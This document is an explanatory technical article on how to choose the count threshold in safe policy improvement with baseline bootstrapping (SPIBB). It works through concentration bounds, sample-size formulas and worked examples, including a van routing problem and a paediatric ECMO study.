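# Choosing the count threshold in safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, and reducing the data its guarantee needs

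## Background: improving a known policy from a fixed dataset

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions and their rewards. It takes a decision rule already in use and a fixed log of what happened under that rule, and computes a new rule that should do better. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) designed the method to depart from the old rule only where the log contains enough examples of the alternative. The user chooses how many examples are enough by setting a number called the count threshold. The new rule may act on chance results in the log if the threshold is too low, and will be the same as the old rule if it is too high.

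A company, a hospital or an investor often has records from its current strategy and wants a better one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, point out that the manager in charge will usually refuse to deploy an untested policy without some assurance of how it compares with the current one. Ordinary reinforcement learning would try the new policy, watch the results and correct it, but often that isn't possible. Laroche and colleagues mention software that runs on many devices at once and is slow to patch, and crop management, where a treatment's outcome may take years to appear. Learning from a fixed log alone is called offline, or batch, reinforcement learning.

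A medical case from November 2026 has all of these features. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) keeps patients alive when their heart or lungs fail, and staff have to keep adjusting the gas and blood flows. *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 78 children, a little over 6,000 hours in all. More data is hard to get, since the international registry lists only 2,394 paediatric ECMO runs for 2021. Testing a new strategy on these children would be unethical, so the clinicians' past decisions have to serve as both the data and the fallback policy.

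### The model and its estimate

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each step yields a reward whose absolute value is at most a known R_max. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action in each state. The baseline policy, π_b, is the one that produced the log, and SPIBB assumes that the user knows its probabilities.

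A discount factor γ, below 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 after ten steps is worth about 0.6 now. The return of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards from the initial state, and V_max is a known bound on the return's absolute value. V_max never needs to exceed R_max/(1 − γ), which is 20 for R_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, and it is often much smaller. For example, V_max = 1 is enough in a task that gives only a single reward of 1, at the goal.

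The true transition probabilities are unknown, so they have to be estimated from counts in the log. N(s, a) is the number of times action a was taken in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that the next state was s′. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the MDP has the same states and actions as the true one, but its transition probabilities are the observed frequencies N(s, a, s′)/N(s, a). These frequencies have no margin of error attached, so one based on three observations is treated the same as one based on three thousand.

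The frequency for a state-action pair that never occurs in the log is 0/0, so the analyst has to choose a convention. Laroche and colleagues tried giving such pairs the maximum value, V_max, but got awful policies that favored unseen pairs, so they used −V_max instead. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, disable the action in the estimated MDP.

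One can then compute the policy with the highest return in the estimated MDP and deploy it, an approach often called "basic RL". Petrik and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that this policy is as good as the baseline. A small example shows how it can be worse.

### Three lucky trips

Every morning a scheduling program sends a van from a depot by one of three roads. The ring road always earns a reward of 0.5, and the back road 0.6. The bridge earns 1 when it is open, which is nine mornings in ten, and −9 when it is closed and the van gets stuck. Its true expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, so it is the worst of the three roads. Each morning involves a single choice, so no discounting is needed.

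The baseline takes the ring road with probability 0.57, the back road with probability 0.40 and the bridge with probability 0.03. Its true return is 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.525. Suppose that the log covers 100 mornings, with 57 trips on the ring road, 40 on the back road and 3 over the bridge, and that the bridge was open for all 3 of its trips. This would not be unusual, because the bridge is open for three trips in a row with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

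In the estimated MDP, the bridge is now open with probability 1 and crossing it earns 1, so plain optimisation sends the van over it every morning. This policy has an estimated return of 1 but a true return of 0, below the 0.525 of the rule it replaces.

Other logs will make the bridge look worse than it is. With one closure in three trips, the estimate would be (1 + 1 − 9)/3, or about −2.3. The estimate is correct on average over all possible logs, but the errors don't cancel out in the choice of route, because the optimiser takes the maximum and so acts on overestimates and passes over underestimates. Over logs with three bridge trips, plain optimisation picks the bridge 73% of the time and the back road otherwise, for an average true return of about 0.16.

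Larger problems create more opportunities for this. Laroche and colleagues ran plain optimisation on a 25-cell grid with four moves per cell, or 100 state-action pairs, using data from a baseline that makes some of the moves very rarely. Even their large datasets contained pairs observed only once or twice, and the optimised policies favoured moves that looked good from those few observations. More data does not quickly fix the problem, because the baseline determines how often each pair is observed.

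### The guarantee

Safe policy improvement asks for a promise about the true MDP, not the estimated one. Write ρ(π) for the true return of a policy π. The new policy π must satisfy

Pr[ ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

In words: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true return is at least the baseline's true return minus ζ.

The admissible loss ζ is an amount of return, in the same units as the rewards. It tells the user how much worse than today things may get while the promise still counts as kept. A ζ above 0 therefore permits a loss. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it a slack parameter for this reason and state outright that improvement need not occur. With ζ = 0 the new policy must at least match the baseline, which is how Petrik and colleagues define a safe policy, and a negative ζ certifies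 an actual gain. (Petrik and colleagues also use the letter ζ, but for the size of the improvement, so their sign is the reverse.)

How strict a given ζ is depends on the scale of the task's returns. In the grid task of Laroche and colleagues, the baseline's return is 0.4 and the best possible return is 0.6. A ζ of 0.1 allows a loss of up to a quarter of the baseline's return. A ζ of 0.4 guarantees nothing, because rewards in that task are never negative and so no policy can return less than 0.

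The failure probability δ is the highest allowed probability that the new policy performs below the floor of ρ(π_b) − ζ. If the baseline repeatedly produced a fresh log and the algorithm computed a new policy from each, at most a share δ of those policies could fall below the floor, or one in ten when δ = 0.1. A real user has only one log and cannot tell whether it is one of the unlucky ones, and δ does not limit how far below the floor the policy falls in those cases. Laroche and colleagues instead hold the log fixed and treat the true MDP as uncertain. Under either reading, the probability describes what the user is justified in believing from the data. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) say explicitly in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that calling a policy safe is a statement about one's belief given the data, not about the policy itself.

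Thomas and colleagues used an earlier form of the guarantee, in which the user chooses any performance floor directly, together with δ, and the algorithm may report that it found no solution. When the floor is tied to the baseline, a solution always exists, because returning the baseline unchanged satisfies the guarantee with ζ = 0 and no risk. The guarantee therefore only limits the damage the optimisation can do, and any improvement has to come from the optimisation itself.

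The guarantee is also only relative to the baseline, so if the baseline is dangerous, the "safe" policy can be dangerous too. Galesloot and colleagues stress that the method assumes the baseline is safe and sets no absolute minimum level of safety. The guarantee also assumes that the environment will behave as it did when the data were collected. If the bridge closes more often next year than it did during logging, the probabilities in the guarantee are only approximate.

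### Copying the baseline where data is thin

To guard against lucky trips, SPIBB has the user set a count threshold, N∧. Any state-action pair with a count below N∧ is a bootstrapped pair, and the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the baseline. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling.) The method gives all the remaining probability in that state to whichever action with a count of at least N∧ has the highest value in the estimated MDP.

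On the van's log the rule gives the following.

| Threshold N∧ | Roads the method may reweigh | New policy | Estimated return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | all three | bridge always | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 4 to 40 | ring road, back road | back road 97%, bridge 3% | 0.612 | 0.582 |
| 41 to 57 | ring road only | same as the baseline | 0.555 | 0.525 |
| 58 and above | none | same as the baseline | 0.555 | 0.525 |

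At N∧ = 0 no pair is bootstrapped and the method is plain optimisation, while at a very large N∧ every pair is bootstrapped and the method returns the baseline. Here a threshold of 41 is already enough to return the baseline, although the ring road has 57 observations, because a state with only one well-observed action leaves nothing to redistribute. Between the extremes the new policy improves on the baseline by 0.057. It still sends the van over the bridge 3% of the time, which makes it 0.018 worse than always taking the back road. The method keeps this 3% because the data contain too few observations of the bridge to judge whether it is good or bad.

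Authors differ on whether a count of exactly N∧ is enough. Engelen and colleagues bootstrap only pairs with fewer than N∧ observations, as in the table, while Galesloot and colleagues also bootstrap pairs with exactly N∧. This one-sample difference would matter for the van at N∧ = 3 but seldom matters elsewhere.

A threshold of 4 works on this log because the bridge has only three trips. If the baseline had crossed the bridge five times, the bridge would have met a threshold of 4 or 5, and the chance of finding it open on all five trips is 59%. It takes 22 trips to bring the chance of seeing no closures below 10%. If closures were ten times rarer and about ten times worse, happening one morning in a hundred with a reward of −99, the bridge's true value would still be 0, but it would take 230 trips to bring that chance below 10%. A log without closures looks the same in both cases, so the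 user cannot tell from it how rare or costly the unseen outcome may be. A guarantee that holds whatever the truth therefore has to assume the worst that V_max allows.

In the ECMO study, raising the threshold brought the policy closer to the clinicians' choices, as expected. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues sorted the patients' conditions into 100 clusters and counted the clinicians' actions in each. The policy from plain optimisation disagreed with the clinicians in 68% of the held-out hours. Disagreement fell to 20% with a threshold of 5, 11% with a threshold of 10, and 9% with a threshold of 15.

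### Two ways of scoring a method

A policy's closeness to the baseline does not measure its quality, and a method that succeeds on one dataset may fail on the next. Researchers therefore test these methods in simulation, where they know the true MDP. They generate a dataset with the baseline, compute a policy from it, calculate that policy's true return, and repeat the process with a new dataset. Laroche and colleagues did this 100,000 times on their small tasks. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) repeated each experiment 1,000 times for each dataset size.

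The mean return is the average over all these runs. It is the return a user can expect from the method before seeing the log, but it can hide a few very bad runs. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 runs end with a return of 0.6 and ten end with −1. The mean is 0.584, well above a baseline of 0.4. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst runs. The 1% CVaR is the mean return over the worst 1% of runs, which is −1 here. The 10% CVaR is the mean over the worst 10%, and the 100% CVaR is the ordinary mean.

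The CVaR figures are averages over the runs with the lowest returns, where each run uses a different dataset. They measure how badly an unlucky dataset can mislead the method, not how badly a single episode can go under a given policy. The guarantee limits how often the return falls below the floor, while CVaR reflects how far it falls in the worst runs. With 1,000 repetitions, the 1% CVaR is calculated from only ten runs.

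The two scores can rank methods differently. On the grid task, plain optimisation beats the baseline on the mean, but its 1% CVaR is poor, sometimes even with very large datasets. Wienhöft and colleagues found that its CVaR was significantly below the baseline's at several dataset sizes on all three of their test problems.

Neither score is available for the children on ECMO, because nobody can compute a policy's true return on real patients. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues estimated returns from the logs, and plain optimisation scored best, at −0.18 against −3.04 for the threshold of 5 and −3.56 for both 10 and 15. That ranking deserves little trust on its own, because the estimate for a policy that departs from the clinicians in two hours out of three depends on actions the clinicians seldom took. The van's log was also misleading about rarely taken actions.

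## 2003 to 2016: why the required count grows with the number of states

The van's threshold of 4 worked by luck, but a guarantee needs a count high enough for any log and any true probabilities. Researchers found one by combining a 2003 bound on how far observed frequencies stray from true probabilities with a 2016 argument about how much such an error can reduce the return. The resulting threshold is millions of observations of every state-action pair, and it rises with each state added to the model.

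### Bounding the error in the frequencies

The L1 error of a state-action pair is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the true probability and the observed frequency. For the bridge, the two next states are "open" and "closed". Their true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, their observed frequencies in the log are 1 and 0, and the L1 error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The L1 error is at most 2, which it reaches when the true and observed distributions have no next state in common.

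Tsachy Weissman and four colleagues bounded this error in a 2003 technical report for Hewlett-Packard Labs. The version that safe policy improvement uses has a short proof.

Frequencies and probabilities both sum to 1, so the total overshoot equals the total undershoot, and each is half of the L1 error. Let B be the set of next states whose frequency is too high. The gap between B's total frequency and its total probability is then half the L1 error, and no other set has a larger gap:

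L1 error = 2 × max over sets B of [ P̂(B) − P(B) ],

where P̂ stands for the observed frequencies. For the bridge, B contains only "open", and its gap is 0.1.

If we choose one set B before looking at the data, P̂(B) is the share of the N independent samples that land in B. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that this share exceeds the true probability of B by t or more at exp(−2Nt²). An L1 error of ε requires a gap of t = ε/2, for which the bound is exp(−Nε²/2).

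The set with the largest gap depends on the data, however, so nobody can choose it in advance. The proof has to allow for every set. There are 2^|S| subsets of the states, and two of them, the empty set and the full set, never have a gap. Adding up the failure probabilities of the others gives

Pr[ L1 error ≥ ε ] ≤ (2^|S| − 2) · exp(−Nε²/2).

This bound covers one state-action pair, and there are |S||A| of them. If each may fail with probability δ/(|S||A|), then all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for ε gives the error bound that Petrik and colleagues use for known rewards. Laroche and colleagues add a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which leaves half of the failure probability for errors in estimated rewards:

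ε = √( (2/N) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ).

The natural logarithm turns 2^|S| into about 0.69 × |S|. The number of state-action pairs, |S||A|, is inside the same logarithm but adds only ln(|S||A|), which is far less.

### Is the linear growth real?

Adding up 2^|S| failure probabilities looks wasteful because the sets overlap heavily, but the average L1 error can still grow with the number of next states. In *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (2020), Qian, Fruit and colleagues consider S equally likely next states. By their calculation, the average L1 error approaches √(2(S − 1)/(πN)) as N grows, so it rises with the square root of S. They use this case to argue against a lemma published in 2017 by Shipra Agrawal and Randy Jia, which seemed to remove the number of next states from the bound altogether.

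With 100 equally likely next states, the average error is about 7.9/√N, while Weissman's bound for a single pair at 90% confidence is about 12.0/√N. The required sample grows with the square of these constants, so using the bound requires roughly 2.3 times as much data as using the average error. A better proof could therefore reduce the data needed here by at most about that factor. A better estimator would not stop the requirement from growing with the number of states either. In *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support*, Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer (2020) cite the classical result that on the order of d/ε² samples are enough for the observed frequencies to estimate a distribution with d possible outcomes to within error ε. They also cite the matching result that no other method can use fewer samples, apart from constants.

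The guarantee needs fewer samples when one outcome is much more likely than the others. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates Weissman's theorem in its full form, where the exponent improves as one outcome comes to dominate. In the grid task of Laroche and colleagues, a move succeeds 75% of the time, and the full form would reduce the required samples by 9%. If one outcome had a probability of 99%, the reduction would be 57%. But to get this reduction, the user has to know beforehand how lopsided the true distribution is. Mardia and colleagues also prove a tighter bound, but it helps when the number of outcomes is large compared with the number of samples, and here it is small.

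The required count grows with the number of states because it is chosen to bound the L1 error in the estimated transition probabilities. Choosing a good policy may not require such accurate probabilities, so later work bounds the error in values directly.

### From transition error to lost return

Suppose that every pair has an L1 error of at most ε. Take any fixed policy and compare its value in the true MDP with its value in the estimated one. At the first step, the wrong probabilities put weight ε in the wrong places, and each unit of misplaced weight changes the value by at most V_max. The same can happen at the next step, discounted by γ, and at every step after that. The total difference in return is therefore at most

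b = εV_max · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = εV_max/(1 − γ).

Here, V_max must bound the return from every state, not only the initial one. It therefore stays at 1 in the grid task, because a cell next to the goal has a value close to 1.

The error b counts twice. Write ρ̂ for the return in the estimated MDP, π̂ for the policy that plain optimisation finds there, and π* for the truly best policy. Then

ρ(π̂) ≥ ρ̂(π̂) − b ≥ ρ̂(π*) − b ≥ ρ(π*) − 2b.

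The outer two inequalities each use the error bound once. The middle one holds because π̂ is the best policy in the estimated MDP. The L1 bound must hold for all policies at once, since the optimiser selects π̂ from the data and may select it because of the errors.

Petrik and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 8, with R_max/(1 − γ) in place of V_max and an additional factor γ. Laroche and colleagues combine it with the bound on ε. Setting ζ = 2b and solving for N gives

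N = 8V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ),

which every state-action pair must reach.

This proof doesn't use the baseline. Since π̂ comes within ζ of the best policy, it is also at most ζ worse than the baseline. A user with this much data could solve the estimated MDP and ignore the baseline, so the formula gives a count sufficient for near-optimality, which is a stronger guarantee than safe policy improvement requires.

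Estimating the rewards adds up to εR_max to the error of each step. If V_max equals R_max/(1 − γ), dropping the factor γ exactly covers this extra error. With V_max = R_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, it does not, and N would have to be 3.8 times larger. The formula still holds for the grid task if the user knows that only reaching the goal gives a reward, because the next state then determines the reward, and the reward plus the later return never exceeds 1.

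N can also be smaller when a task has no negative rewards. All values then lie between 0 and V_max, and Qian and colleagues show that this halves the effect of misplaced probability, which divides N by four. The standard formula does not include this reduction because it allows values anywhere between −V_max and V_max.

### What the formula asks for

Wienhöft and colleagues illustrate the bounds with four actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, and all later comparisons here use the same values. With these values, the factor in front of the logarithm is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000.

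| States | Logarithm | Samples per pair | Smallest possible log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.9 | 8.0 million | 0.8 billion steps |
| 100 | 78.3 | 25 million | 10 billion steps |
| 1,000 | 704.4 | 225 million | 900 billion steps |

The last column assumes that the log covers all pairs evenly, which no real baseline would do. The values in that column grow roughly with the square of the number of states, because adding states adds pairs and increases the number of samples each pair needs.

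Each additional state doubles the number of subsets, which adds 320,000 × 0.69, or about 220,000 samples, to the requirement for every pair. At 100 states, the subsets account for 22 of the 25 million samples, and the number of pairs and the failure probability account for the other 3 million. By comparison, lowering the failure probability δ from 0.1 to 0.001 adds only about 1.5 million samples per pair, regardless of the number of states.

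The required count N is proportional to 1/ζ², where ζ is the admissible loss. At 25 states, halving ζ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises N from 8 million to 32 million, and doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers N to 2 million.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95, is often called the horizon because it indicates how many steps ahead still matter. If V_max stays the same, N grows with the square of the horizon, so γ = 0.99, with a horizon of 100, needs 25 times as many samples, or about 200 million per pair at 25 states. In a task that can pay a reward at every step, V_max may grow with the horizon too, and N then grows with the fourth power of the horizon for a fixed ζ. Petrik and colleagues test their methods on buying and selling energy with a battery, using γ = 0.9999. Compared with γ = 0.95, this multiplies N by 250,000 even if V_max does not change.

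These figures are somewhat too low for a real log, because Hoeffding's inequality assumes N is fixed before sampling, while the number of visits to a pair in a log depends on where earlier moves led. A crude correction is to require the bound to hold at every count up to the log's length, which multiplies the term inside the logarithm by that length. For a log of a billion steps, this adds nearly 7 million samples per pair, though tighter corrections add fewer.

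### When the number of successors is known

The exponent |S| comes from assuming that any action might lead to any state. Wienhöft and colleagues describe it as an over-approximation of the branching factor, the number of next states that one state-action pair can lead to. If the user knows that no pair has more than k possible successors, the proof needs only the subsets of those k states, and 2^k replaces 2^|S|:

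N = 8V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^k/δ).

The user doesn't have to know which k states they are. A state with probability zero never appears in the data, so it contributes nothing to the L1 error.

A move on the grid can end in at most four cells, so k = 4. This lowers the requirement at 25 states from 8.0 million to 3.3 million samples per pair. A model with 1,000 states and the same k would need 4.5 million instead of 225 million. The requirement still grows with |S|, but only logarithmically, because the number of pairs grows. The random test problems of Laroche and colleagues have 50 states and are built so that each action leads to four of them. For these problems, the formula with k = 4 gives 3.5 million instead of 13.7 million.

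This knowledge must come from outside the log, for example from a map, the rules of a game or the physics of a device. In the energy problem, Petrik and colleagues treat the battery's behaviour as known and only the price as uncertain. The price has ten levels, so there are at most ten outcomes to learn about, although the full model has 1,000 state-action pairs.

The proof requires a k that does not depend on the sample, so counting the successors that appear in the log is not a valid way to set it. Such a count tends to be too small when the log is missing a successor. The bridge was open on all three logged trips, so counting gives k = 1. Weissman's factor 2^k − 2 is then zero, and the bound implies that the frequencies are exactly right, although their L1 error is 0.2. This false guarantee would result from 73% of all logs with three bridge trips.

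Observed successors can still be of use in a different theorem. Cohen and colleagues show that when nothing limits the number of outcomes, no sample size is large enough for every distribution, so a promise made in advance is impossible. They then prove a bound that the user can compute from the observed frequencies alone. For a single pair with failure probability δ′ it reads, in terms of L1 error,

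L1 error ≤ (2/√N) · Σ √(observed frequency) + 6 · √( log(2/δ′)/(2N) ).

The sum is never more than the square root of the number of observed successors. The constants are larger than Weissman's because k is unknown. Suppose that four successors have been observed for each pair. In the setting above, this bound requires up to 42 million samples per pair at 25 states, five times more than assuming that every state is reachable. The two approaches require about the same number of samples at around 200 states. At 1,000 states, this bound requires up to 56 million instead of 225 million, but that is still about twelve times the 4.5 million that would suffice if the user knew beforehand that there were only four successors.

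### One rare pair spoils the guarantee

The formula requires N samples in every pair because the proof uses the largest error in the model. Before its last step, the proof by Petrik and colleagues uses a smaller quantity, the average error weighted by how often a policy visits each pair. But one of the policies is π̂, which may often visit the pair whose value the data most overestimate, as the van does with the bridge. The proof therefore replaces the weighted average with the maximum.

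A single pair with few observations then determines the result. At 25 states, the bound on ε stays above 2 until a pair has 13 observations. The L1 error can't exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative until then. With ε = 2, the loss formula gives ζ = 80, in a task where every policy's return is between 0 and 1. Laroche and colleagues report that the largest error would have been 2 in all of their experiments.

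Thirteen observations are far too few to make the guarantee useful. On the grid, the guarantee rules nothing out until ζ drops below 0.4, which requires about 500,000 samples of the rarest pair, even if the other 99 pairs have billions.

Good baselines make this worse because they rarely take non-optimal actions. One of Wienhöft and colleagues' test problems has 376 states and a baseline that takes each non-optimal action with probability one in 100,000. In the setting above, the formula requires more than 83 million samples of each such action, which means more than 8 trillion visits to the state where it is available. SPIBB avoids this by requiring the count only for the state-action pairs whose probabilities it changes.

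## 2017 to 2019: the count threshold becomes a parameter of the algorithm

Petrik and colleagues sought the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the baseline across every MDP consistent with the data, a more ambitious objective than solving the estimated MDP. They proved this problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large instances in reasonable time. Laroche and colleagues developed SPIBB for a weaker goal that an ordinary solver can reach. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, call SPIBB the first tractable algorithm with a guarantee of approximate improvement.

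In the first version of SPIBB, from 2017, the user chooses an accuracy ε for the transition probabilities and a failure probability δ, and the L1 bound determines the threshold N∧. In the 2019 version, the user picks N∧ first, runs the algorithm, and then calculates the loss ζ that the guarantee permits. Engelen and colleagues call this common practice.

### The algorithm

SPIBB takes the log, the baseline's probabilities and the threshold N∧, and proceeds as follows.

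1. Count every state-action pair in the log, and mark those with fewer than N∧ observations as bootstrapped.
2. Build the estimated MDP from the observed frequencies and average rewards.
3. Starting with the baseline as the current policy, compute Q(s, a) for every pair. This is the expected return in the estimated MDP from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.
4. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every bootstrapped action. Give all the remaining probability to the well-observed action with the highest Q.
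5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values stop changing.

The repetition is necessary because a better choice in one state raises the value of every action that leads there. The final policy has the highest estimated return among all policies that agree with the baseline on the bootstrapped pairs, a set that Laroche and colleagues call Π_b. Apart from the copying in step 4, which adds almost nothing to the computing time, the procedure is ordinary policy iteration, a standard way of solving an MDP.

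Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with a state that has four actions.

| Action | Estimated value Q | Baseline probability | Bootstrapped? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 |

The baseline gives a₂ and a₃ a total probability of 0.7, and the method moves all of it to a₃, the better of the two. This raises the estimated value of the state from 2.6 to 3.0. Plain optimisation would always take a₄, for an estimated value of 4, but that estimate comes from too few observations to trust. The new policy still takes a₁ one time in ten, although a₁ looks worst, because its estimate also comes from too few observations. A variant that can also lower the probability of bootstrapped actions would drop a₁ here and raise the estimated value of the state to 3.2. *Safe Policy Improvement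 Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) points out that this variant has no theoretical guarantee.

Removing poorly observed actions altogether can hurt performance, because the baseline may depend on actions it seldom takes. Laroche and colleagues tried this in 2017 on a grid where hitting a wall was penalized, with a baseline that tended to walk along the walls. The good moves led away from the walls, so they were rare in the log. At some dataset sizes the method removed these moves, and both its mean return and the returns of its worst runs became much lower.

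### The guarantee and its two terms

Theorem 2 of Laroche and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true return of the new policy π is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N∧) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ) ) − [ ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π_b) ].

As before, ρ̂ is the return in the estimated MDP. The term with the square root is an allowance for statistical error. The bracket is the measured improvement, which is how much better the new policy looks than the baseline in the estimated MDP. (The main text of the 2019 paper misprints the logarithm outside the root, which would make the statistical term about five times too large at 25 states. The appendix has it inside, as do Simão and colleagues.)

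The measured improvement is never negative, because the baseline is one of the policies in Π_b. Scholl and colleagues leave out the measured improvement when they restate the theorem. Their version is still correct, but it can only limit a loss. In the original version, ζ is negative when the measured improvement is larger than the statistical term, and the theorem then guarantees a gain.

Raising N∧ shrinks the statistical term in proportion to 1/√N∧, so multiplying the threshold by 100 divides the term by 10. It also shrinks the measured improvement or leaves it unchanged, because each additional bootstrapped pair removes policies from Π_b. On the van's log, the measured improvement is 0.445 for thresholds up to 3, 0.057 for thresholds from 4 to 40, and 0 from 41 onwards. The improvement of 0.445 is not real, since it belongs to the policy that always takes the bridge. A low threshold allows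 errors of this kind, so the statistical term has to be large enough to cover them.

Simão and colleagues describe this as a trade-off controlled by 1/√N∧. When the algorithm returns the baseline, as it does for the van at thresholds of 41 and above, the true loss is zero, but the formula still gives a positive ζ. A large ζ therefore means the theorem's guarantee is weak, and the actual risk may be much smaller than ζ.

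The theorem covers a single threshold N∧ chosen in advance. A user who wants to compare ten thresholds and keep the one with the lowest ζ can give each a tenth of δ. On the 25-cell grid, this adds only 2.3 to a logarithm of 24.9.

The statistical term in ζ is much larger than the measured improvement. With V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, it equals 565/√N∧ on the grid, while the measured improvement can't exceed 1. For any threshold below about 27,000, doubling N∧ therefore lowers ζ even if it eliminates the measured improvement entirely. As a result, minimising ζ on a log of ordinary size returns the baseline.

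### Why poorly observed pairs do not break the proof

The 2016 argument needed a small L1 error for every pair. A bootstrapped pair can have an L1 error close to 2, and the new policy still uses it. The 2017 proof did not deal with this properly, because it bounded the error only for well-observed pairs but added up errors along whole trajectories, which also pass through bootstrapped pairs.

The 2019 proof avoids the problem by using options, a standard reinforcement learning method for treating a series of steps as one action. For each well-observed pair (s, a), the option starts by taking a in s. In the next state, it draws an action from the baseline. If that action is bootstrapped, the option takes it and draws again in the state that follows. If the action is well observed, the option ends before taking it, and the policy may choose again.

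In the four-action state above, the two bootstrapped actions have a total probability of 0.3. An option that arrives there continues with probability 0.3 and ends with probability 0.7, which is the probability that step 4 could reassign.

Every policy in Π_b, including the baseline, now amounts to a rule for choosing the next option whenever one ends. The bootstrapped actions are inside the options, where all these policies behave identically. In the resulting decision problem, every available choice begins with a well-observed pair.

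If the baseline collected the log, each logged visit to (s, a) also started one run of the corresponding option, so the log holds at least N∧ samples of where that option ends. The L1 bound from the 2016 argument then applies to the option's endings, with N∧ as the number of samples and ε as the error limit.

Errors in the ending probabilities change the return by at most εV_max per option. Errors in the reward collected on the way may add another εV_max. Each option lasts at least one step, so the discounted sum over successive options is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of one. For every policy in Π_b, the true and estimated returns therefore differ by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). Using this once for the new policy and once for the baseline gives

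ρ(π) − ρ(π_b) ≥ ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π_b) − 4εV_max/(1 − γ),

which is the theorem.

An option can end many steps from where it began, because the baseline may pass through several poorly observed cells. It can therefore have more than four possible end states, even though each move on the grid has at most four successors. So replacing 2^|S| with 2^k, which works when every state-action pair has enough data, does not automatically work for SPIBB.

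Another problem with the argument is that the L1 bound assumes the options are fixed before sampling, but the counts in the log determine which pairs are bootstrapped and therefore what the options are. A crude repair is to require the bound to hold for every possible set of bootstrapped pairs. The grid has 100 pairs and so 2^100 such sets. Covering them all adds 69 to the logarithm and nearly quadruples the required count. A sharper argument might need a much lower count.

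The L1 bound also doesn't directly cover the estimate that SPIBB uses. It applies to how often an option's logged runs ended in each state, whereas SPIBB computes the probability of each end state by chaining one-step transition frequencies from the estimated MDP. Chaining usually gives a smaller error because it also uses visits to the bootstrapped pairs from runs that started elsewhere.

### Why the baseline must have collected the log

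In the 2017 version, Laroche and colleagues did not state that the baseline must be the policy that produced the data. The 2019 proof depends on this condition, because a log from another policy contains runs of different options.

Suppose this van can either stay at its depot and earn 0.5 for certain or drive to a second depot. At the second depot, the baseline takes the bridge half the time and the back road otherwise, so the true value of being there is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The baseline nearly always stays at the first depot, so its return is close to 0.5.

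The log was collected by a more cautious policy, which sent vans to the second depot thousands of times but across the bridge on only three of those trips. The bridge was open each time. SPIBB treats the bridge as bootstrapped and copies the baseline's probability of crossing it, which is one half. In the estimated MDP, however, the second depot is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so SPIBB sends every van there and the true return drops to 0.3.

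The method followed its own rule, since staying and driving over both had plenty of data. If the baseline had collected the log, about half of the thousands of trips to the second depot would have gone over the bridge, and the log would have shown the closures. A bootstrapped action can be rare in the baseline's own log only if the baseline seldom reaches the state or seldom takes the action there, and in both cases the action has little influence on what follows a well-observed pair.

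SPIBB also has to know the baseline's probabilities to copy them, which is a problem when people made the decisions. Simão and colleagues estimate these probabilities from how often each action occurs in each state, and prove a guarantee relative to the true baseline with a larger ζ. The amount added to ζ depends on the number of logged runs from the initial state. On the grid, with R_max = 1 and another 0.1 of failure probability for estimating the baseline, reducing that amount to 0.1 takes about 25 million runs.

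### A threshold that can be set in advance

Someone planning how much data to collect doesn't yet know the measured improvement. Wienhöft and colleagues therefore set it to zero, its lowest possible value, and solve the theorem for the threshold:

N∧ = 32V_max²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) · log(2|S||A|2^|S|/δ).

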